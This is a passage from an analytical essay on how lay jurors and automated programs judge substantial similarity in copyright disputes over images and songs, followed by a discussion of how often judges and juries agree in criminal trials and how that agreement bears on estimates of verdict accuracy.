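Jurors decide whether the similarity is substantial, and Tushnet notes that a shift on a rating scale need not change a yes-or-no finding. Whether it does depends on each juror's threshold. If everyone in the effort experiment had treated a rating above 5 as substantial, being told of the longer preparation time would have raised the share finding substantial similarity from 74% to 83%. With the threshold at 9, the share would have risen from 20% to 29%. The same information would change few verdicts on works whose similarity is far from any juror's threshold.

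The participants also worked alone and spent only a few minutes on the task, whereas jurors deliberate and can correct or encourage one another. Balganesh and colleagues accept that the volume of evidence at a trial could outweigh a single fact about effort. They also note that their wording was brief and neutral, while a real jury may face a sympathetic artist and an obviously self-interested copier. The effect could therefore be smaller or larger in a courtroom, and the experiments don't show which.

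At trial, the same similarities can help the plaintiff twice. Plaintiffs often prove copying by pointing to features the works share, and jurors who accept that proof may then see the works as more alike. Balganesh and colleagues worry that this makes infringement easier to prove, although they think the effect may be smaller when similarity was the main evidence of copying.

### Whether the shift is an error

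Balganesh, one of the three researchers, had already argued in *The Normativity of Copying in Copyright Law* (2012) that a finding of similarity should include a moral judgment. On this view, jurors deciding whether two works are substantially similar are deciding whether the defendant wronged the author by taking value from the work. A juror who reacts to the author's two months of labour is then doing roughly what the test requires. The joint article says courts could either try harder to keep labour out of the comparison or admit that similarity stands in for wrongfulness, but it does not choose between them.

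The argument has some support in *Arnstein*, where the jury's task was to decide whether Porter had "wrongfully appropriated" something of Arnstein's. But it is harder to defend when the moral consideration is effort, because the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that hard work does not earn copyright protection. If courts want jurors to judge wrongfulness, judges should tell them so, which would let defendants answer the accusation. The participants in these experiments had clear instructions to compare only the works. By that standard, the shift was a mistake, even if courts ought to ask a different question.

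### Pointing out the similarities

Lawyers also point out alleged similarities to jurors. In *Is the Lay Audience Real or Fake?*, Lee and Moshirnia describe an experiment on whether lay people find substantial similarity more often after being told what the alleged similarities are. They expect that people do. If they are right, they suggest, a jury is a "litigation audience" rather than a lay one, and courts should replace *Arnstein* with a test of what ordinary audiences perceive. They have released the question, design and hypothesis, but no results.

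Even a clear result would have two possible explanations, because a list of similarities can help viewers notice real borrowing they had missed or lead them to see borrowing that isn't there. Another group could read a list of differences, like those a defendant's lawyer would point out to a jury, to test whether the effects of the two lists cancel out.

Even without instructions, a question's wording can affect people's answers. Tushnet discusses work by Kate Klonick, who drew on psychologists' findings that people give more weight to shared features when asked how similar two things are, and to distinctive features when asked how different they are. The order of comparison also matters. Americans saw more similarity in "Mexico is like the United States" than in "the United States is like Mexico". Klonick infers that owners of famous works have an advantage in court, because jurors compare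 the accused work with a more prominent one.

### When an AI system made the later work

Avery and Schuster (2025), in *AI Artists on the Stand*, changed only the maker of the later image. Their 397 US participants read about a company that wanted advertising pictures "in the style of" a fictional painter, described as little known. The company hired a freelance designer in one version and used an AI image generator in the other. All participants saw the same pictures and read that copyright does not protect style.

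Participants rated their agreement that the works were "substantially similar" from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). The average was 3.32 when the maker was an AI system and 2.60 when it was a person. The midpoint is 3, so on average participants mildly agreed in the first case and mildly disagreed in the second. They were also more willing to say they would find infringement as jurors when the maker was an AI system (3.20 against 2.35). A repeat with new participants and a small business in place of a large company found a comparable gap in similarity ratings (2.92 against 2.29), though both averages were below the midpoint.

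Avery and Schuster also asked how similar the pictures looked, without using the legal phrase. The averages were 4.10 for the AI version and 3.81 for the human one, a difference that was not significant. The gap on the legal question was more than twice as large, which suggests that more of the effect arises when people decide how much similarity is too much than when they compare the pictures. Balganesh and colleagues could not have found this because they asked only for similarity ratings. Participants also considered the use of AI less fair and less ethical, as a moral explanation would predict. Some may have assumed that an AI system copies more literally than a designer does, but that assumption is relevant to whether copying took place and should not affect how alike people judge the pictures to be.

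Kamper and colleagues (2025) found lay people less responsive to background facts in two studies, with 235 and 119 participants, of artworks derived from earlier material. The extent of the changes influenced whether people saw the new work as transformed by far the most. Whether a person or an AI system had made the source material hardly mattered, and the effort behind that material affected only ratings of creativity. The finding about AI is compatible with Avery and Schuster's, because they varied who made the later work, not who made the source. The finding about effort is harder to reconcile with the half-point shift that Balganesh and colleagues found, though that shift came from one pair of photographs.

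### Automated scores for generated images

US courts still require copyright owners to plausibly allege substantial similarity before a claim over an AI model's output can go forward, according to Whitford (2026), in *US judges stay true to ‘substantial similarity’ test*. No developer can put every generated image before a panel of people, so researchers have built programs to compare images. Many of these programs reduce the legal question to a number. *AMCR* (2025) treats an image as infringing if its similarity score exceeds a set threshold. *On Copyright Risks of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) measures how close two images are in a neural network's internal representation and sets the threshold at 0.85, a figure that corresponds to nothing in the legal test.

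Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CopyJudge*, tried to follow the courts more closely. Their system uses a model that can read images to break both pictures into elements such as composition and colour, then discard those that copyright is unlikely to protect. Three copies of the model score what remains, read one another's reasons and revise their scores for up to five rounds. A further model gives the final score. The researchers used GPT-4o, which newer models have long surpassed, but even a better model would need to be checked against human judgments.

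Most of those judgments came from a dataset that Wang, Sun and colleagues built for another purpose in *Image Copy Detection for Diffusion Models* (2024). They trained ten professional labellers to score how far a generated image replicates a real one, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (totally). Each labeller received 4,000 pairs and set aside about 600 doubtful ones for a vote. Only one labeller scored each of the remaining pairs (about 85%), so nobody can calculate how well labellers agree on them. Wang and colleagues explicitly did not address the dispute over infringement. Liu and colleagues made the decision to count every score of 4 or 5 as infringing.

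The labellers were therefore judging replication, and they were not told to separate protected from unprotected elements. Asking how far one picture "replicates" another also hints at copying, which put them in much the same position as the participants who read that an image was a copy. If the hint raised their scores, it probably did so across the whole dataset, so comparisons within the data would not reveal it.

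CopyJudge matched these labels on 75.67% of the test pairs. Only about a quarter of the dataset scores 4 or 5, so a program that never found infringement would be right about as often. The published results imply that CopyJudge caught roughly half of the pairs that counted as infringing, that about half of the pairs it flagged did not count as infringing, and that its kappa was about 0.35. Some of the shortfall may come from inconsistent labelling, but each pair has a single label, so it is impossible to say how much.

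CopyJudge did far better on images of well-known cartoon characters and artworks, with accuracy of 92% and 93%. Liu and colleagues had chosen these 120 images themselves, picking one infringing and one non-infringing image from each of three image generators for every character or artwork. The high accuracy therefore means that CopyJudge's verdicts usually matched its makers' own classification of examples they had picked to represent each side. They acknowledge that a shortage of labelled data makes it hard to evaluate how well the system matches human judgment.

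Legal experts in *From Imitation to Innovation* (2025) mostly evaluated the system rather than judging similarity themselves. Ten experts and artists rated the quality of its explanations for 100 AI-generated works. Five legal professionals then tried it on 19 infringing images from real cases and gave it 4.50 out of 5 for its interface, clarity, detail and recommendations. A system could earn those scores by explaining wrong answers well. Because all 19 images infringed, the trial also could not test whether the system wrongly flags images that don't infringe.

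### Automated scores for generated text

*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2026) compares texts under EU law. Its system, PSALM, uses a language model to rate similarity in features such as narrative voice, character and plot, and to check for exceptions such as parody. Scharrenberg and Sun applied it to versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 that they had trained further on translated works of historical Dutch literature, and the similarity scores rose after that training. They say legal experts still need to establish how the scores relate to infringement. The choice of features also depends on the legal system, because US law does not protect style and a high style score alone would not support a claim there.

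Scharrenberg and Sun report that an earlier system, AIStorySimilarity, gave scores for plot and character that correlated with human annotators' scores at between 0.72 and 0.85. The annotators judged how similar the stories were, not whether one had taken too much from another. A high correlation also reflects only relative scores, so a program could rank stories much as people do and still put far too many above the threshold for infringement.

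## Song pairs: performance, question wording and agreement with courts

Jurors can directly examine what the law protects in a dispute over pictures, but usually not in a dispute over songs. A Jotwell review of research on music juries explains that a song on the radio normally carries two copyrights, often with different owners. The composition copyright covers the melody, harmony, rhythm and lyrics, while the recording copyright covers the performers' choices, such as the tempo, key, phrasing and instruments. A band that plays someone else's tune in a new style may infringe the composition copyright without infringing the recording copyright.

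When the dispute is about the composition, jurors should ignore the performance. But few of them can read sheet music, so courts let them listen to recordings, and the jurors then have to separate the tune from the way someone played it.

### One tune in two performances

The law professor Jamie Lund tested whether lay people can do this in *An Empirical Examination of the Lay Listener Test in Music Composition Copyright Infringement* (2011). Lund used two pairs of songs from real lawsuits. The first pair was Mariah Carey's "Thank God I Found You" and the older "One of Those Love Songs". According to Lund's page on the experiment, *Music Copyright Project*, randomly chosen participants heard the two songs with the same tempo, key, instruments and style, while the rest heard them performed differently. Both groups heard the same compositions and answered under a standard jury instruction on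 substantial similarity.

The share of listeners who found the songs substantially similar fell from 86% when the performances matched to 15% when they differed, although neither composition had changed. No experiment with image pairs found an effect nearly this large.

The second pair, "Feelings" and "Pour Toi", gave a weaker result in the same direction. A real jury had found those two songs similar, and Lund's explanation is that performance matters less when songs are nearly identical. The Jotwell review adds that the order in which people heard the pairs might also be responsible. If Lund is right, performance most affects judgments of songs that are neither clearly alike nor clearly different, which are also the songs people are most likely to fight over in court.

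This effect is hard to defend as a moral judgment, the way Balganesh defends jurors' reactions to copying, because playing a song at the same speed as an earlier one does the earlier songwriter no wrong. But 15% is not the correct figure either. People can only hear a composition through some performance, and although matching arrangements can suggest a false likeness, contrasting ones can also hide a real one.

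Lund considered several remedies, including expert evidence, special verdict forms and playing more than one recording of each piece. Playing several recordings seems the most promising for this problem, since a juror who hears the same tune as a ballad and as a dance track is more likely to notice what stays constant. But Lund doubted that any of these remedies would do much while jurors understand so little about what makes a composition legally original, or about how disputed songs relate to older music that anyone may use.

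### Forty decided cases

Marvin Gaye's family said that "Blurred Lines", the 2013 hit by Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams, infringed Gaye's "Got to Give It Up". In the lawsuit, the two sides disagreed about whether the jury could hear Gaye's full recording or only a rendering of the sheet music deposited with the Copyright Office. The family won more than $5 million.

Yuan, Cronin and colleagues (2023), in *Perceptual and automated estimates of infringement in 40 music copyright cases*, compared the two options using decided cases. They took every suitable case from the online Music Copyright Infringement Resource. The cases dated from 1915 to 2018 and came from seven jurisdictions, with 30 from the United States. Courts had found infringement in 18 and none in 22.

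The researchers prepared up to three versions of each disputed passage, which lasted 25 seconds on average. The first was the original recording, and the second was the melody alone, played on a synthetic piano, with both songs in the same key and at the same speed. The third was the lyrics as text, which wasn't possible for six cases about instrumental music. Of the 51 participants, 28 heard the recordings and 23 judged the melodies and lyrics, so nobody encountered the same tune or words twice. They read the jury instruction Lund had used, rated how similar the two passages were from 1 to 5, and said whether the second infringed the first.

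Because courts have traditionally treated melody as the main test of infringement, Yuan and colleagues expected people who heard only the melody to match the courts best. They didn't:

| Version | Average share of answers matching the court |
|---|---|
| Full recording | 57.9% |
| Melody only | 57.5% |
| Lyrics only | 51.5% |

Someone who answered "no infringement" every time would have agreed with the courts in 22 of the 40 cases, or 55%, and individual listeners did barely better. The lyrics did not help, which is unsurprising because many of the disputes were not about words.

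The same listeners performed much better when their ratings were pooled. For each case, Yuan and colleagues averaged the 1-to-5 similarity ratings of everyone who heard the recordings, then looked for the cutoff that best separated the cases where courts had found infringement from the rest. With that cutoff, the averages matched the courts' decisions in 83% of cases.

### Why the pooled figure is so much higher

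Part of the gap comes from averaging, which cancels much of each listener's individual error. The rest arises because a listener who answers yes or no has to decide how much similarity is enough. Most of these listeners set a high cutoff and usually answered no. Suppose that cases in which courts found infringement get an average rating of 3.2 and the others get 2.5, but every listener wants at least a 4 before saying "infringes". They will nearly always say no and match the courts about 55% of the time, even though they rated the songs in the infringement cases as more alike. Choosing a cutoff of 2.9 afterwards would recover that information. Yuan and colleagues found that the similarity ratings predicted the courts' decisions better than the yes-or-no answers did.

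*Perceptual vs. Automated Judgements of Music Copyright Infringement* (Yuan, Oishi and colleagues, 2020) reports case-by-case results from an earlier pilot, which make it possible to separate the effect of pooling judgments from that of fitting a cutoff. In the pilot, 20 people judged 17 of the 40 cases. Individuals who heard the recordings matched the courts 58% of the time. A majority vote among them would have matched the court in 11 of the 17 cases, opposed it in four and tied in two. Averaging their similarity ratings and setting the cutoff at 3.35 matches the court in 14 cases, or 82%. So a simple vote helps somewhat, and the fitted cutoff adds about as much again or more.

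The 83% is probably too high, because Yuan and colleagues chose the cutoff using the same 40 cases they then scored. The best cutoff for any sample partly fits that sample's quirks. After the pilot they advised future researchers to set the cutoff on one group of cases and test it on another, but the 2023 figure doesn't come from such a test. A real panel also has no correct answers to fit a cutoff to, so 83% is better as a description of the information in the listeners' ratings than as a prediction of how a jury of them would decide.

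The participants were also not typical jurors. The first author recruited them, and 48 of the 51 were native speakers of Chinese, which may have made the lyrics harder to judge because most of the songs were in English. Musicians did no better than the others, but only 11 participants had more than two years of musical experience, too few to show whether training matters.

### Programs that match melodies

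Yuan and colleagues compared the listeners with a program that calculates "percent melodic identity". It takes written versions of two melodies, moves them into the same key and gives every note the same length. Then it lines the two sequences up, using a method that biologists developed for comparing genetic sequences, and counts the positions where the notes are identical. The score is:

**percent melodic identity = 100 × identical notes / average length of the two melodies**

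Two melodies of 20 and 24 notes that share 11 notes would score 100 × 11 / 22, or 50%. With a cutoff of 44.6%, also fitted to the same cases, the program matched the courts in 30 of 40 cases, or 75%. It correctly flagged 14 of the 18 infringements and wrongly flagged six of the other 22 cases. A second program, Musly, compares the overall sound of recordings and matched the courts in 27 cases.

People's lead over the programs, 83% to 75%, amounts to three cases, which is too few to establish that people are better. The lead also depends on analyzing people and programs in the same way. In the pilot, the programs seemed to do better, with 71% each against 58% for people, because the researchers had fitted cutoffs for the programs but not for the listeners. In 2023 they changed the method of analysis and came to the opposite conclusion, both for the original 17 cases and for the full set.

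The programs also have problems. Musly's best cutoff moved from 32.8% in the pilot to 43.0% in the larger study, so any threshold fitted to so few cases may be unreliable. Percent melodic identity requires someone to transcribe the tune first. When Yuan and colleagues corrected some old transcriptions for the pilot, the program's result changed from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in three.

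Earlier programs scored higher. Yuan and colleagues describe one by Müllensiefen and Pendzich that matched 18 of 20 court decisions, partly by giving more weight to musical patterns that are rare among 14,063 pop songs. This weighting is closer to the law than counting notes, since the jury instruction limits protection to elements uncommon in the genre. But all 20 cases were about melody, so the comparison favours the older program.

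### What the melody leaves out

The pilot's results for single cases explain why removing the performance did not help more. Listeners rated similarity from 1 to 5 in these examples:

| Songs | Recordings | Melody only | Identical notes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Alone Again (Naturally)" / "Alone Again" | 4.20 | 2.90 | 53% | Infringement |
| "Hand Clapping Song" / "My Love Is Your Love" | 3.75 | 2.60 | 71% | No infringement |
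| "Till You" / "Phantom Song" | 3.15 | 4.35 | 45% | No infringement |
| "He's So Fine" / "My Sweet Lord" | 2.50 | 3.25 | 58% | Infringement |

When the melodies were played on the same piano in the same key, ratings rose in the last two rows, as one might expect from Lund's experiment, because the performances matched. Ratings fell by more than a point in the first two rows because the piano version also removed words, accompaniment and sounds that the recordings shared. Some of these belong to the composition, so playing only the melody removes protected material along with the performance. A court that let jurors hear nothing else would sometimes hide copying from them.

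"My Sweet Lord" is the clearest conflict between lay listeners and the other methods. A judge ruled that George Harrison had subconsciously copied "He's So Fine" and called the two the very same song with different words. The program matched more than half the notes. Yet 15 of the pilot's 20 listeners found no infringement in the recordings. Their response is a reason to doubt the ruling under Judge Frank's theory in *Arnstein*, which holds that copyright protects what pleases lay listeners. If copyright protects against the taking itself, the listeners missed the copying.

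### Court decisions as the right answers

Calling 57.9% "accuracy" assumes that the courts were right and were answering the same question as the listeners. Neither is always true. The listeners had to judge similarity, but a defendant can also win by showing that he never had access to the earlier song. That happened with "Till You" and the Andrew Lloyd Webber song in the table, and in a case about the Bee Gees' "How Deep Is Your Love". A listener who found the tunes substantially similar may have been right but still been counted as wrong. In another case, two recordings used nearly identical drum patterns, but the judge dismissed the claim without a full trial because the patterns were so common.

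"Blurred Lines" has a different problem, because lawyers and musicians still dispute the verdict. One of the three appeals judges dissented, objecting that the family's expert had based the claim of similarity on short fragments nobody owned. In the phrase the expert stressed most, 45% of the notes matched, about as many as could match in two random melodies from the same scales. The appeals court let the verdict stand largely because it could not review the question after a full trial.

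This weakens an argument Yuan and colleagues make for playing full recordings to juries. They found that pooled ratings of full recordings matched past decisions best, and they suggest that recordings may help jurors decide correctly. But courts have commonly let jurors hear recordings. If the performance swayed those jurors as it swayed Lund's participants, new listeners who hear the same recordings will tend to repeat the same mistakes, which will raise their agreement with the past decisions. Lund's design avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on knowing the correct verdict, only on keeping the compositions the same.

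### Easy pairs and hard pairs

The pilot also paired each defendant's song with a song picked at random from one of the other lawsuits, a check that the later study dropped. With the same instructions, the same 20 people gave the expected answer almost 100% of the time on these unrelated pairs and about 58% of the time on the disputed pairs. They were clearly paying attention and could apply the instructions, so most of the difference must come from the songs.

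Agreement among the listeners follows the same pattern. Their split on each pair can be calculated from the share who matched the court, and in 9 of the 17 disputed pairs the split on the recordings was no more lopsided than 12 to 8. Two listeners picked at random would have given the same answer on about 53% of the disputed pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Their chance-corrected agreement (kappa) is about 0.06, which is close to none. If they agreed on 99% of the unrelated pairs, combining both sets would raise kappa to about 0.36 without any change in the listeners' hearing or understanding of the law.

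An agreement figure therefore reflects the items judged as much as the people judging them. Lawsuits are an extreme set, because the two sides rarely pay for a full trial when the result is obvious. Yuan and colleagues mention one exception in their collection, a Japanese dispute that settled before any court ruled. The melodies were identical, and the publisher apologised for its songwriter's infringement. Agreement on this pair was among the highest in the pilot, but five of the 20 listeners still found no infringement when they heard the recordings.

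A company that labels chatbot answers can choose its mix of items in a way courts cannot. Its raters will agree on nearly all answers sampled from ordinary conversations, because most will be plainly harmless. Agreement will drop if the raters see only answers that an automatic filter flagged as doubtful, even if they are just as careful. Comparing agreement figures between two datasets can therefore be misleading without also comparing how hard the items were.

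Easy items may also change how people judge the hard ones. Yuan and colleagues suspected that the unrelated pairs had affected the pilot's other ratings, and there is some sign of this. Listeners in the pilot, who heard many unrelated songs, found infringement in about half of the disputed recordings. In the 2023 study, without the unrelated songs, most answers were "no infringement", and the average similarity rating for "He's So Fine" and "My Sweet Lord" fell from 2.5 to below 2. Disputed songs could well sound more alike after a run of unrelated ones. This is a guess, because the participants and most of the cases also differed between the studies. An easy test would be to give two groups the same disputed pairs and add the unrelated pairs for only one group.

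### Infringement or fair use

Listeners' verdicts depend on the question they are asked as well as on the songs. In *Does Fair Use Matter?*, Lee and Moshirnia (2021) had people decide the same music case under either the ordinary infringement test of substantial similarity or fair use. The summary in *Lee and Moshirnia (2021)*, an entry in the Copyright Evidence catalogue of copyright research, lists 503 participants, all recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants found no liability 50.7% of the time under substantial similarity and 60.2% under fair use.

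This shift is much smaller than Lund's, and it isn't necessarily an error. Fair use depends on things that similarity leaves out, such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market, so a sensible person could answer the two questions differently. People who knew more about music or law were more likely to find no liability under fair use, and the effect was stronger for legal knowledge, which suggests they were responding to what the rule meant. Participants were also less confident under fair use, perhaps because they had to balance several factors.

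Lee and Moshirnia found this result less surprising than the fact that musicians have mostly avoided fair use as a defence except for parodies. Defendants usually argue that the songs are not similar enough, and on this evidence some of them may be choosing the less favourable question. In a real trial, though, a defendant can contest similarity and also plead fair use, and jurors who have just found that he took too much may be less generous about fair use than people who start with that question.

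The share of answers that raters flag would probably shift in a similar way if AI developers asked them whether the system should be allowed to give an answer instead of whether the answer is harmful.

### Musicologists as witnesses

Music trials usually include experts who analyze the songs for the jury. In *Do Experts Matter?*, Lee and Moshirnia (2022) used a simulated lawsuit to test whether this testimony changes lay people's decisions. When each side had its own musicologist, the testimony had little or no effect. A single court-appointed expert had a significant effect, but only on people without musical training or knowledge.

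The most likely reason is that a lay person cannot tell which of two confident musicologists is right, and so relies on the songs instead. Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) found something similar outside music in *Competition in the Courtroom*. They gave people easy and difficult problems, and competing experts by themselves did not help unsophisticated participants decide as sophisticated ones did. The musically trained participants in Lee and Moshirnia's study could presumably judge the music for themselves, which would explain why the court's expert did not influence them.

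Lee and Moshirnia suggest that courts could appoint more neutral experts, control more strictly how experts dissect the songs, or even exclude musicologists from trials. Their experiment shows that a neutral expert can change lay people's minds, but it doesn't show that the expert makes them more accurate. If one witness moves all the untrained jurors in the same direction, they will agree more with one another whether or not the witness is right. Opposing experts, by contrast, have a reason to point out each other's mistakes.

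Excluding musicologists altogether would go too far if jurors must still decide whether the defendant copied at all. Yen (2024) argues in *The Evidentiary Use and Misuse of Forensic Musicology in Copyright Litigation* that courts now use musicologists' testimony in ways that confuse juries, but that musicologists are well qualified to identify formal similarities and explain whether they suggest copying. A lay listener can tell whether two choruses sound alike, but is unlikely to know how many older songs use the same four notes.

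## How often judges and juries reach the same verdict

Comparing lay listeners with past court decisions is imperfect because the court sat through a whole trial and the listeners heard less than a minute of music. Criminal trials allow a fairer comparison, since the judge hears the same witnesses as the jury and usually forms an opinion about the verdict. In the 1950s the law professor Harry Kalven and the social scientist Hans Zeisel began asking judges for that opinion.

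### What the judges reported

For *The American Jury* (1966), Kalven and Zeisel of the Chicago Jury Project sent questionnaires to judges because they could not listen to juries deliberate. According to *Jury Decision Making*, researchers had taped several juries' deliberations in a federal court in 1955, and the resulting protest led the federal government and most states to ban access to jury rooms. In the questionnaires, 555 judges reported on 3,576 criminal trials, giving details of the case, the jury's verdict and the verdict they would have reached without a jury.

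Few researchers tried to repeat the study until Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues did so on a smaller scale in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (2005). They used data that the National Center for State Courts had collected in 2000 and 2001 from trials for serious crimes in Los Angeles, Maricopa County (which includes Phoenix), the Bronx and Washington, DC. In a questionnaire, the Center asked judges for their own verdict before the jury announced one, which reduced the risk that the jury's decision would influence them. Jurors filled in questionnaires too, so the researchers no longer had to rely on judges' opinions of what jurors thought. The four courts were not a representative sample, because the Center was studying deadlocked juries and had picked two of the courts for that reason.

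Juries failed to reach a verdict in 5.5% of the older trials and 8.8% of the newer ones. Kalven and Zeisel counted half of these "hung" juries as convictions and half as acquittals, a split they took from one experienced prosecutor's estimate, as Hans, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, in *The Hung Jury*, explain. This method produces the agreement rates that people usually quote, 78% for the 1950s and 75% for 2000–01. It is simpler to leave hung juries out, as Farrell and Givelber (2010), in *Liberation Reconsidered*, did when they recalculated the older figures:

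| | Jury acquitted | Jury convicted |
|---|---|---|
| **1950s: judge would acquit** | 479 | 79 |
| **1950s: judge would convict** | 602 | 2,217 |
| **2000–01: judge would acquit** | 37 | 16 |
| **2000–01: judge would convict** | 51 | 186 |

Judge and jury agreed in 2,696 of the 3,377 older trials (80%) and 223 of the 290 newer ones (77%).

### Agreement when most defendants are convicted

Some of this agreement would occur by chance, because juries convicted about 70% of the defendants and judges would have convicted over 80%. A judge who ignored the evidence and found every defendant guilty would have matched the jury in 68% of the older trials and 70% of the newer ones.

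Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. In the newer study, judges would have acquitted 18.3% of defendants and juries acquitted 30.3%, so chance agreement is 0.183 × 0.303 + 0.817 × 0.697, or about 0.625. Kappa is then (0.769 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or 0.38. The same calculation for the 1950s gives (0.798 − 0.620) / (1 − 0.620), or 0.47. If judges and juries had each acquitted half of the defendants and agreed just as often, kappa would have been 0.54 in the newer study and 0.60 in the 1950s. The judge, the jury or both favoured acquittal in 104 of the newer trials, but both did so in only 37.

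The four courts also differed a great deal:

| Court | Trials | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maricopa County | 79 | 89% | 0.68 |
| Los Angeles | 67 | 88% | 0.57 |
| Bronx | 68 | 66% | 0.21 |
| Washington, DC | 76 | 64% | 0.19 |

Eisenberg and colleagues point out that lawyers decide which cases to plea-bargain and which to take to trial, and that a local jury's reputation for acquitting would affect those decisions. The four courts may therefore have tried different mixes of easy and hard cases, which would change the agreement rate as it did with the easy and hard pairs of songs. So the difference in agreement rates doesn't necessarily mean that people in the Bronx judge evidence less consistently than people in Phoenix.

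### Close cases and lenient juries

Judges and juries disagreed most often when the evidence was neither strong nor weak. In a later batch of Kalven and Zeisel's questionnaires, judges said whether each case was close or clearly pointed to guilt or innocence. Judge and jury agreed in 614 of 675 clear cases (91%) but only 307 of 516 close ones (59%).

In the newer study, judges and jurors rated the evidence on a seven-point scale. Judges and juries agreed on the verdict in 70% of the trials that the judge put in the middle of the scale, compared with 86% of those where the judge thought the prosecution's evidence was strong. The middle group accounted for 45 of the 66 disagreements, or 47 of 63 when trials were grouped by the jurors' ratings instead.

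Kappa, by contrast, is lower when the evidence is strong. It is 0.31 for the trials with middling evidence and about zero for those with strong evidence. The judges would have convicted in all but one of the 113 trials with strong evidence, which produces the kappa paradox again, so percent agreement is the better measure for those trials.

When judge and jury disagreed, the jury was usually more lenient. In the 1950s, juries acquitted 602 defendants whom the judge would have convicted and convicted 79 whom the judge would have acquitted. In 2000–01, the numbers were 51 and 16. Much of this disagreement follows from the difference in acquittal rates. In the newer study, juries acquitted 88 people and judges would have acquitted 53, so they had to disagree about at least 35, even if they would have ranked the cases identically from weakest to strongest. That accounts for more than half of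 the 67 disagreements in the newer study and 523 of the 681 in the older one. The song listeners' high cutoff for infringement had a similar effect.

Eisenberg and colleagues conclude that juries demand stronger proof than judges do. When judges rated the evidence at the midpoint of the scale, they would have convicted about 65% of the time, while juries convicted about half the time. When judges rated it one step stronger for the prosecution, the rates were over 90% for judges and nearly 80% for juries. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for the charge, the make-up of the jury and the judge's or jury's view of the evidence. In Maricopa County, however, juries were slightly harsher than judges, though the difference could easily be due to chance. In civil cases, Kalven and Zeisel again found 78% agreement, but *Jury Research in America* notes that the disagreements did not favour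 either side.

Disagreement between judge and jury mostly didn't increase with the complexity of the evidence, as it should have if jurors acquitted because they were confused. Judge and jury agreed in 76% of the trials that judges rated simple and 81% of those they rated moderately complex. Agreement dropped to 54% in the most complex trials, but there were only 13 of them. Juries with more education were, if anything, more likely to acquit when the judge would have convicted. If ignorance explained the leniency, they should have been less likely to. This pattern was weak, and in most of the statistical models it could have been due to chance.

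### Estimating accuracy without knowing the truth

Nobody knows how many of these defendants were guilty, so it might seem impossible to say how often the verdicts were right. The statistician Bruce Spencer realised that the agreement rate sets a limit. If every case has a correct verdict and the only choices are "guilty" and "not guilty", then whenever judge and jury disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. In 100 trials with 77% agreement, there are 23 disagreements and therefore at least 23 errors between the two of them. Their average error rate is at least 11.5%. If A is the agreement rate, then:

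**average accuracy of judge and jury ≤ (1 + A) / 2**

Spencer (2007), in *On Measuring the Balance between Wrongful Convictions and Wrongful Acquittals*, states this as an upper limit on the accuracy of judges or juries, whichever is less accurate. The limit is about 88% for the newer trials and 90% for the older ones. The more accurate of the two could be above it. Juries might even have been right every time, if judges were wrong in every disagreement.

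The limit is generous because it assumes that judge and jury are never wrong together. To estimate how often they are, Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, starts by supposing that both are equally accurate and that their errors are independent. If each is right with probability p, they agree when both are right, with probability p², or both are wrong, with probability (1 − p)². So A = p² + (1 − p)², and solving for p gives:

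**accuracy = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2**

With A at 0.77, the square root is about 0.73 and the accuracy about 0.87, or roughly one wrong verdict in eight. The estimated accuracy for the 1950s trials is 89%. The equation has a second solution, 13% for the newer trials, because a judge and jury who are both nearly always wrong will also agree often. Agreement alone cannot rule this out, so choosing the higher figure means assuming that courts do better than a coin toss.

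More seriously, the errors are unlikely to be independent. Judge and jury listen to the same witnesses, and a convincing liar can fool both. Suppose this happens in 10 of every 100 trials. Those 10 trials count as agreements although both verdicts are wrong. To bring total agreement to 77%, judge and jury must agree in about 67 of the other 90, which by Spencer's formula means that each is right in 85% of them. Each is then right in about 76 of the 100 trials, rather than the 87 implied by independent errors. Similarly, if raters all favour long answers, their agreement can overstate their accuracy.

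Spencer distinguishes two definitions of a correct verdict. Under the first, the verdict matches what the defendant did, and under the second, the evidence in court justified it. Jurors who convict because of persuasive false testimony are wrong by the first definition but may be right by the second, so errors that judges and juries share matter more under the first.

The 87% estimate also falls if judges are more accurate than juries, which Spencer thinks is likely. If judges were right 10 percentage points more often, the estimate for juries would be 82%. The estimate could instead be too low if juries sense the judge's opinion and react against it, but that is probably rare.

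### Wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals

A single accuracy figure counts convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one as equally bad, which criminal law does not. Spencer used the ratings of the evidence to fit a more detailed statistical model of the newer trials. The model assumes each case has a true state, guilty or not guilty, that is not observed, and estimates the error rates that best explain the observed mix of verdicts and ratings.

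| Estimate for the 2000–01 trials | Jury | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that are correct | 83% | 88% |
| Innocent defendants convicted | 25% | 37% |
| Guilty defendants acquitted | 14% | 2% |
| Wrongful convictions per 100 trials | 7.1 | 10.5 |
| Wrongful acquittals per 100 trials | 9.8 | 1.3 |

On these estimates, judges are right more often overall, but they would convict more innocent people. Someone who cares much more about wrongful convictions than wrongful acquittals could reasonably prefer juries. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The estimated number of wrongful acquittals per wrongful conviction is only about 1.4 for juries and 0.13 for judges.

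These estimates vary widely with the trials and the model used. When Spencer left out five trials in which the jury had rated the prosecution's evidence weak but convicted anyway, the estimated share of innocent defendants whom juries convict fell from 25% to 17%. Joseph Gastwirth and Michael Sinclair applied a different model to the burglary and car theft trials in the 1950s data and got an estimate below 1%, with a large margin of error. The model also estimates the "true state" from patterns of agreement. If judge and jury both acquit a guilty man because the evidence is thin, the model will probably class him as not guilty. Spencer wrote that the estimates are "no basis for action other than future studies".

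### Why juries acquit when judges would convict

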